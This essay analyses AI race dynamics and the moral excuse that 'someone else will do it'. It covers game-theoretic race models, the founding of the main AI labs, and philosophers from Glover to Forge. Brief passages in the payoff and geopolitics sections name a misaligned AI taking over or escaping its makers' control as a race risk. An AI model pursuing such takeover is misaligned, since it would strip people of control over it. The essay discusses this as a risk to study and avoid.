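Speed adds to risk mainly by leaving less time for precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that AI develops twice as fast in a race. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. People who favour speed reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be so. But much safety research is testing models for danger,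 and a warning is of little use to a company that won't stop for fear of falling behind. Better models can also do little to shorten the time that laws and treaties take.

### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the trade-off between speed and safety. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the first AI counts.

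A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score, so the team gains little. If µ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

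Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Rivals might reach it by each shaving a little off their safety in response to the others, again and again. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

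s = µ/(en)

and if µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The formula explains why more teams make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its own recklessness.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about one another. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones don't need to. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

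The following table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a case where µ is 2. The percentages are the chance of disaster, and they illustrate how the model works rather than forecast real outcomes.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
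| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information generally raise the risk, with two exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. If µ and enmity are both low, teams that know one another's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. The risk when teams know no capabilities, including their own, is still never higher than in either of those cases.

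In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. The leading companies now test one another's released models and know that they are only months apart. This is closer to the last column, where a close runner-up makes the race more dangerous. A capable newcomer tends to narrow the leader's margin, whatever its intentions.

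### What a careful newcomer would have to change

All the teams in this model are equally willing to cut corners, so it leaves out the careful firm that the argument for building is about. A careful firm could still improve matters in two ways consistent with the model.

A newcomer could reduce enmity between teams. When each team knows its own capability, the risk of disaster is 25 per cent with three teams at an enmity of 0.5, compared with 33 per cent with two teams at an enmity of 1. A third team that halved every team's enmity from 1 would therefore lower the risk, despite adding a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

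A new team could also reduce how much safety holds teams back in the race. Armstrong and colleagues do not include this, but it is easy to add. If a unit of safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one, cutting k has the same effect as raising µ to µ/k. In the table, a third team raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent when enmity is 1 and each team knows its own capability. To bring the risk back to 33 per cent, the newcomer's published techniques would have to cut k by a quarter for every team, which is a demanding but not absurd target.

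The model is too pessimistic in assuming that safety always slows a company down. Training AI models on people's preferences made them both better behaved and easier to sell. The model is also too optimistic because it ends when the first AI is built, while real companies keep competing after one of them succeeds.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that how people build AI matters enormously in a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build it. Anyone who founds an AI company adds to that number, though he treats it as a given.

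### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The three best-known AI laboratories each began partly out of worry about AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and a year later Legg said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic began in 2021 as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast.

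DeepMind's effect on speed is the hardest to judge. It started when few companies were interested in general AI, and its program AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, persuaded many people that the field was worth investing in. But Google was already investing heavily in AI, and DeepMind had a safety research team early on. DeepMind may have contributed most to the race simply by belonging to Google, since OpenAI's founders were reacting to that ownership.

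OpenAI most clearly sped up the race, because ChatGPT ended Google's caution about chatbots within months. Satya Nadella, the CEO of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said in early 2023 that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Another company might have set off the same rush, but Character.AI's earlier launch had caused no such alarm. OpenAI's work with DeepMind on preference training belongs under both r and a.

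Anthropic has the best case for having added more safety than speed. Its scaling policy gave others something to copy, and because the company held Claude back in 2022, it probably did little to start the rush of 2023. But by 2026 its models were putting much more pressure on rivals, and Mowshowitz objects to this. A firm's *a* can grow for years after the firm enters, so a founder who estimates it on the first day will probably underestimate it.

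Anthropic's founding is also hard to reconcile with the model. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. They thought splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the halves somehow forgot what each other could do. OpenAI had promised something like a merger in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Anthropic's founders instead split one team in two, and each half knew very well what the other could do.

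Even small errors add up along such a chain. If three firms enter in turn, each with r at 10 per cent and a at 20 per cent, as in the invented example, a risk of 20 per cent grows to 25.2 per cent. Each founder compares entering with staying out of a race that earlier firms have already begun, and is unlikely to count the next company founded in reaction to their own. Arguably, though, OpenAI's a should include some of Anthropic's.

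A company already in the race can slow down to try to make up for any speedup it caused by joining. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If that rule applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that a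 firm cannot easily undo a speedup it has caused.

### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Whether competitors who all fear the race can agree to hold back depends on which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, each side does best by doing what the other does. Each will hold back if confident that the other will, and mutual restraint is then stable because neither side gains by breaking it.

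Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states that see AGI as a prisoner's dilemma are closer to a stag hunt. They set out four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is racing or probably will.

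They grant all four at first, then show how the payoffs change as they add considerations. The table gives one state's payoffs, but they care only about the order, not the exact numbers.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
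| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because such a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, might take over. Someone might use an obedient AI to seize power, a rival might start a preventive war, or people might gradually hand over control to machines without deciding to. Technical work on making AI obedient addresses only misalignment. Lowering the payoff does not by itself remove the dilemma, since racing still gives each state a higher payoff whatever the other does.

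Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because being slightly ahead may not be enough to dominate anyone. Rivals can steal models, train their own on the outputs of the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is right in the strict sense, but on these numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the other side races, so a nervous government would still race.

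The case against racing therefore depends on the last row. Once mutual restraint is worth 5, the game is a stag hunt. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 5p from holding back and 1 + 2p from racing, so holding back is better if p is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff to 5 because states that cooperate could share safety research, check one another's compliance and lower the risk of war. They do not estimate how likely such cooperation is, and a reader who doubts it can accept the rest of their argument and still think the third row applies.

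Cooperation needs a way to check compliance, which voluntary pauses usually lack. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That gives investors some evidence, but a rival government could hardly base its security on it.

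States might also hold one another back with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a regime in which each power sabotages any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this regime could delay superintelligence, but they doubt it could last. Better algorithms would eventually let states do the work without large data centres, and a mistaken strike could lead to nuclear war.

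### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a selfish state would stop racing. In their model, a frontrunner state and a laggard state each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival does, and −C if anyone loses control. W is the winner's advantage, and at its maximum of 1 the loser gets nothing. Loss of control can therefore be worse than total defeat, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat the two as equally bad at full enmity.

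The remaining variables are the frontrunner's lead and σ, the uncertainty about the technology. With a small σ, a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Let s be the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, let q be the chance that the rival would win if both did the same, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state will pause, provided its rival does, if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races if

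C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The outcome then depends on how much worse loss of control is than defeat, measured as a multiple of the gap between defeat and victory. A mutual pause is stable only if this multiple is at least about 1.6. Below that, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

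Both thresholds fall if there is less to win or more uncertainty. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces them to about 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping W at 1 and raising σ to 0.2 reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by hurrying when its effort is less likely to decide the outcome.

A state that is behind is harder to restrain. If σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. The frontrunner will then pause against a racing laggard once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will race against a pausing frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Opponents of a unilateral American pause expect this outcome, and the model gives them some support.

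The authors also claim that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters by experts, polls of Americans, and the AI safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. This is the weakest part of their case, since public concern doesn't mean a government is willing to give up an advantage. They concede that competition still dominates. In their model, each state moves only once and behaves like a single person with settled aims. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that someone then builds superintelligence safely, and both assumptions favor a pause.

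The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is another author, so his two papers are not independent support for each other.

### War and loss of control

Dung also co-wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which approaches the subject through international relations. The three risks are that a state may lose the race, the race may lead to war, and everyone may lose control of what they build.

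Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt weaker nuclear powers to automate their launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might both expect to win a war. A state that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. They are cautious about this last possibility, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power is a desperate step. They think the danger would be greatest if AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, or in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

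Rendall and colleagues also answer the best-known argument that racing makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, then give up part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous stage arrives. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States reached that stage, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They especially doubt the second assumption, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

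Their alternative begins with safety research that states share even with adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons because it did not want a Soviet accident. A government can likewise share methods for controlling AI, even without an agreement with its rival.

### If a hostile state races on regardless

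People who argue for building on geopolitical grounds think all this assumes a rival who can be persuaded. Amodei wrote in his January essay, according to Semafor's summary, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. If an authoritarian state will race whatever anyone else does, a democracy that holds back still faces most of the danger, because the rival's AI can escape control too. The democracy also risks being dominated by the rival. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a state whose rival is certain to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

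Rendall and colleagues take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic. They argue that no state is certain to race, and that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. They add that China did not yet appear to be aiming for superintelligence when they wrote. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and American officials have repeatedly loosened the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be surprising in an all-out race.

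This evidence is limited. A government planning to race might not say so, and Chinese companies can compete with American ones without a decision from Beijing. Roussel and colleagues report, for example, that Alibaba's chief executive has set out a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. No one knows for certain that China will race, or that it would stop if America did.

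Even if a rival is certain to race, whether to join depends on how much worse losing control would be than losing the race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that is level with its rival would rather pause alone if C is above 8.9. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end the human species, and that a Chinese victory would be terrible but survivable, might well put C higher than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point in a footnote. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, so he finds the danger of racing easier to accept.

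Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This policy does not require knowing China's intentions in advance. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. The pause would shrink that lead, and a determined rival could use the negotiations to catch up, but the United States would find out whether restraint is possible.

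The geopolitical version of the argument is also much weaker for a firm than for a government. It may justify a democracy in keeping an AI industry at the frontier. But if American developers are only months apart, as Amodei says, the country's lead over China hardly depends on any one of them. A company cannot easily claim both that domestic rivals would quickly replace it and that democracy would fall behind if it left. To make the second claim, it would have to be the leader or have something the others could not supply.

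A new frontier developer may help the state it fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while keeping out a determined government requires the fifth. Each company that trains a frontier model gives foreign spies another target, and each one that sells access gives foreign developers another model whose answers they can copy.

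## Whether "someone else will do it" is a moral justification

If the first six steps of the argument for building hold, the technology is coming, the firm is easy to replace, it would behave better than its replacement, and its entry does not speed up its rivals enough to cancel the benefit. Building then has the better expected outcome. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1970s about whether that makes it right, mostly with weapons scientists in mind.

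A single example with invented numbers makes their answers easier to compare. Two firms, Alder and Birch, are developing a desktop machine that makes DNA to order. Hospitals want it, but sooner or later someone will use it to make a pathogen. Alder's machine would check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and Alder expects misuse to kill 60 people even so. Birch is three months behind and plans no checks. If Alder sells its machine, Birch loses its market and gives up. If Alder refuses, Birch sells its own, and the expected death toll is 100. If neither sold one, nobody would die in this way. Leaving aside the machine's benefits, Alder can expect to save 40 lives by building it.

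People tend to treat several questions about such cases as one: whether Alder may build, whether it deserves blame if it does, whether it owes anything to those who die because of its machine, and whether refusing would be required, optional or wrong. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong and deserves no blame, yet he owes the owner for the furniture. A would-be poisoner who mistakes sugar for poison and puts it in someone's tea deserves blame but has no damage to repair. "Someone else would have done it" might therefore answer one of the questions about Alder and leave the others open.

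### The scientist and the bandits

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. It opens with a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover remarks that if this excuse is good, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not cover, because even a hired killer could say that someone else would take the job. Few people would accept the excuse from a killer, but those who judge an act only by the difference it makes to the outcome will struggle to say what is wrong with it.

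A similar excuse is that one's own act makes too small a difference to matter. Glover rejects it with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they plan another raid but have begun to feel guilty. One of them proposes that each bandit take one bean from every plate, since each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody can notice the loss of one. They do this, and the villagers again lose their whole lunch, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English wording that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reprints.

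Glover concludes that harm is divisible. Where harm is a matter of degree, if a hundred acts too small to notice together make a noticeable difference, each has done a hundredth of the harm. In his example, every bandit took a hundred beans, so each did as much harm as if he had emptied one plate. A student whose objection appears in *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from a Pomona College ethics course, doubted that this proves much, because everyone in Los Angeles adds to the smog but each person's fraction may be too small to make anyone's driving wrong.

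The principle of divisibility counts against a company that calls its share of a risk negligible, but it does not rebut Alder's excuse that the total risk would be larger if Alder were not involved.

Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the natural reply to Alder, which is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved that way. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But the scientist's policy is to take the job only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it, and if everyone followed that policy, there would be as much weapons research as there is now. A stricter test that forbade people to consider what others will do could have disastrous results. A country might disarm alone because it would be good if all countries disarmed, and its neighbours might then destroy it.

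Glover thinks side effects usually defeat the excuse that someone else will do it. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful work, which the next applicant would probably not have done. Colleagues who respect him may think better of the field if he accepts the job, whereas refusing on principle does a little to make the work disreputable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can get away with, he has to deceive his employers every day, and Glover doubts that a person can keep such a habit out of the rest of his life.

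Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. When a small party wins more votes, it looks more electable and wins still more. A refusal could also start a spiral, although Glover admits that nobody can predict where one will begin.

Glover contrasts an unknown scientist, who changes the moral climate very little, with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A leading AI company is in Russell's position. Rivals can copy its safety policy, but they can also copy its reasons for building, as a series of founders has done since 2015. Calculations of how much the company speeds up AI development can miss this harm, because it comes from changing what people in a profession consider respectable.

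Still, side effects don't always favour refusal. Glover thinks he may have to accept the excuse from an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work, and that doing so would be better than inventing absolute prohibitions to avoid it. He adds, half joking, that people should sometimes keep quiet about such cases. Most people reason less carefully and favour their own interests, so the results could be disastrous if everyone reasoned this way. An AI company can hardly keep quiet, since it needs the argument to persuade recruits and governments.

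### George the chemist

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is offering George the post partly because this other man alarms him.

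George's argument for taking the post is the argument for building, applied to one job. The research will happen anyway, someone else would fill the post, and it is better that George does. Like a firm, he also has a financial motive. His case is easier than a firm's because he would do good by working without enthusiasm, and so would not speed up the research. A careful AI developer, by contrast, has to build models nearly as capable as its rivals' to have much influence.

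Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that brings about the most well-being, would tell George to take the job. Williams thinks they would also have to find this answer obvious, and he does not. He traces their answer to "negative responsibility", the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George's duty would then depend on the other chemist's character. He could refuse the job if the other man were lazy, but because the man is zealous, George must spend his career on work he abhors. Williams calls this, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he means the link between a person's actions and the commitments that person has built a life around.

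Williams argues against utilitarianism that George does not see his opposition to these weapons as one more preference to weigh, and that nobody can reasonably demand that he start. This argument does not rest on how miserable the job would make George. A utilitarian can add that misery to the sum, and it will seldom be large enough to change the answer. If taking the job is right, a consistent utilitarian should even regard George's guilt as irrational.

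But integrity does not always justify refusing. Williams also describes Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he says the utilitarian's questions alone cannot show this. He suggests it may matter that the people at risk are there in front of Jim.

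Alder's situation falls between George's and Jim's. As in Jim's case, more people will die if it refuses. But Jim has the captain's word for what will happen, while Alder has a forecast about a competitor. Another difference is that the villagers are begging Jim to accept.

Williams's appeal to integrity also works better as a defense for people than for companies. An engineer who finds Alder's work abhorrent has George's reasons for staying out, and Alder cannot claim she has a duty to join because the next candidate would be worse. The appeal is a much weaker objection to a founder whose deepest commitment is to making the technology safe, since building is how that founder pursues it. Showing that the founder is wrong would require a different argument.

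Glover replied to Williams in the same 1975 paper. He argues that people often decide one of their moral feelings is mistaken without losing their identity. Someone might recoil from experiments on animals, for instance, then reconsider after thinking about what medicine has gained from them. He also suspects that the appeal to integrity relies on the disputed belief that causing a death is worse than knowingly allowing one. And he thinks that people who care too much about keeping their own hands clean harm others by doing so. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, for example, an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

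Glover grants that people may admire a refuser. If Jim said that he simply couldn't shoot, he would be showing a splendid character trait that had too much power over him. Judging a person is different from judging the act, so people can admire Jim for refusing and still think he should have fired. Conversely, Alder's directors might be right to build and still deserve contempt, if they only wanted the market and never cared about the 40 lives.

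The dispute remains open. In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh lists the integrity objection among the objections that have turned most philosophers against utilitarianism, and tries to answer it.

### Replaceability as careers advice

In the early 2010s, choices like George's became the subject of practical advice. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, argues that some people would do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving money away than by working for a charity, partly because workers are replaceable. If a charity would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, a new employee adds only the difference between the two, whereas the next candidate for a banking job would probably not have donated much of the salary. He also considers the objections that a morally controversial career may harm people or damage one's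 integrity.

*The replaceability effect*, an article by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill helped to found, applies the idea to harmful work. It discusses an aspiring investment banker who would give away half his income but worries about the harm he would do. The article answers that what matters is what his choice brings about, not what he does directly. It compares focusing on what he does directly to pushing paramedics aside to treat his own injured parents, which would be crazy even though he would be doing the saving himself.

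80,000 Hours had told people that their direct impact was typically near zero and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. Readers then took replaceability for a stronger consideration than it was. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation wrote that it might have been better not to draw attention to the idea. Glover had predicted something like this forty years earlier. Todd and MacAskill's *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) concluded that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to choose a career that directly causes significant harm, even if its benefits seem greater.

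One weakness of the simple argument is that the person replaced goes on to do other work. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect. If George takes the weapons post, the zealous chemist finds another job, perhaps in another weapons laboratory, and displaces somebody there, who moves on in turn. The effect of George's choice is the sum of all these moves, and it may be much smaller than the difference between what the two men would do in the post. Similarly, if Alder beats Birch to the DNA machine, Birch's engineers will build something else, perhaps just as carelessly.

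A critic on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre argues that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do but share responsibility for harm with many others, so the harm feels lighter. The critic cites Allen, who says he spent more than three decades on Wall Street. Allen asked how much everyone involved in turning mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." If he is right, the bankers together did more harm than they could have repaid, even if each of them was replaceable.

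### Two killers

Allen's bankers illustrate a general problem for consequentialists that Kagan (2011) describes. If enough people do a certain thing, the results are bad, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one person does it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that the difference one makes is usually what counts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a hundred miners trapped by floodwater. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If she joins, she can claim a fifth of the credit, equal to 20 lives. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so her joining saves no one and the other ten die. Parfit concludes that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off without it, and harms them only if they would have been better off without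 it.

He then gives a case where this seems to go wrong. X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither killer makes any difference, so on Parfit's definition neither harms him, and it seems to follow that neither does wrong. Parfit calls this absurd. He argues that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all behaving differently, which in this case is X and Y.

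For a firm that builds because a rival will, the most useful cases are two in which one person kills a victim before another person's poison can. In both, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. In the first, Y then kills the victim painlessly before the poison works, and Parfit says that both act wrongly. In the second, Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that will also kill the victim at once and painlessly. Parfit says that Y does what he ought to do and that X is the real murderer. Y does not belong to the group that did the harm, because Y would not have killed anyone if X had not used the poison.

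Birch, three months from selling its machine, is like X after the victim has drunk the poison. Suppose Alder builds only because Birch is about to, and would stop if Birch did. Then Alder is like the Y who saves a life, and the harm is Birch's doing. But if Alder would have built the machine anyway, for the money or because it thinks the machine is worth having, then the two firms harm people together and Alder acts wrongly. Few real companies fall clearly into either case. For example, Amodei has reasons for building AI that would remain if no rival existed.

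If two competitors would each stop when the other stopped, neither can defend itself by saying "they would have done it anyway." Either could have prevented the deaths by stopping first, so each harms people in the plainest sense. But neither may ever find out that the other would stop unless they ask each other.

Parfit's principle also requires a second act. Birch has already done most of the work on its machine, but the zealous chemist in George's story has done nothing yet and would do the research only if George refused. George's research would not be part of a set of acts, so the example of the two killers does not help explain why he might be wrong to take the job.

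Philosophers disagree about why belonging to a set should matter. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that each killer's shot is wrong because it tends to cause the death, whether or not it adds to the total, and not merely because the killer belongs to a set. He does not claim that Parfit is right, only that anyone who agrees with Parfit about the killers should give this reason. On his account, Alder cannot defend itself by saying it was merely one of a group, because people would use its own machine to make the pathogen.

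Parfit changed his mind in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. There he says that the killers together act wrongly but that neither does so individually, in the sense of doing what would be wrong if he knew all the facts. He treats blame as a separate question, which depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If they planned the killing together, each did wrong in agreeing, since that made the other more likely to shoot.

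The draft also shows when a firm should refuse to build on its own. Suppose Alder is no more careful than Birch, so 100 people will die whichever firm sells the machine. Refusing cannot make things worse, and if there is any chance that Birch will refuse too, it might save all 100 people. Setting aside what it would lose, Alder should refuse. The claim that someone else will do it is therefore not by itself a reason to build, and a small reason not to build remains.

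Alder's greater care is what changes the answer. If p is the chance that Birch would also hold back, refusing leads to 100 × (1 − p) expected deaths and building leads to 60. Refusing is better if p is above 0.4. More generally, refusing is better when

p > 1 − (deaths if the careful firm builds ÷ deaths if the rival builds)

A firm that is only 5 per cent safer than its rival should refuse to build if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the rival would stop as well. A small safety advantage therefore justifies building only when the firm is nearly certain that its rival will build anyway.

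### Taking part and making the means

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, argues that people who knowingly join a shared project are accountable for what the whole group does, not only for the difference they make themselves. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand aircraft took part. No single crew's bombs made much difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds every crew accountable for all of it, because each intended to do its part in something they were doing together.

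This applies more clearly inside Alder than between Alder and Birch. Alder's engineers, managers and investors share a plan, and none of them escapes responsibility for the 60 deaths by pointing out that the company could have hired somebody else. Alder and Birch are competitors and share no plan, and Kutz treats harms that involve no shared plan, such as pollution, as a harder problem. Being accountable also differs from having done wrong. Kutz is mainly interested in how others may respond to someone who took part, and he thinks victims can demand more than onlookers can.

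John Forge, an Australian philosopher of science, comes closest to addressing George's situation. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), he argues that weapons research is wrong without a special justification, because weapons designers provide the means to harm people. For Forge, the claim that the research prevents worse harm is not enough, because a design lasts for decades and its maker cannot know who will use it or against whom. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle to defend the Soviet Union, and militias and criminals worldwide have since used it. A justification may also stop applying, as Joseph Rotblat decided his had when he left the atomic bomb project.

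On Forge's view, the zealous rival gives George no excuse, because George would be providing the means of harm himself. Alder's machine is not a weapon, because people want it for medicine and using it to kill is misuse. Forge's argument would apply to Alder if the company sold a machine meant for making pathogens. AI fits neither case neatly, since the same model can summarise documents and help to select targets. Forge's view gives a company more reason to refuse a targeting contract than to refuse to build the model.

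### The verdicts on Alder

None of these philosophers discusses a case quite like Alder's. The table shows what their principles seem to imply.

| Account | Should Alder build? | Does it deserve blame if it does? | Does it owe the victims anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glover | It must, unless side effects would cost more than 40 lives | Not for the act, though its motives may be bad | Only if paying them does more good than other uses of the money |
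| Williams | Arithmetic alone cannot decide, and people deeply opposed to the work may refuse | Left open | Left open |
| Parfit in 1984 | It must if it would stop when Birch stopped, and otherwise it must refuse | Left open | Left open |
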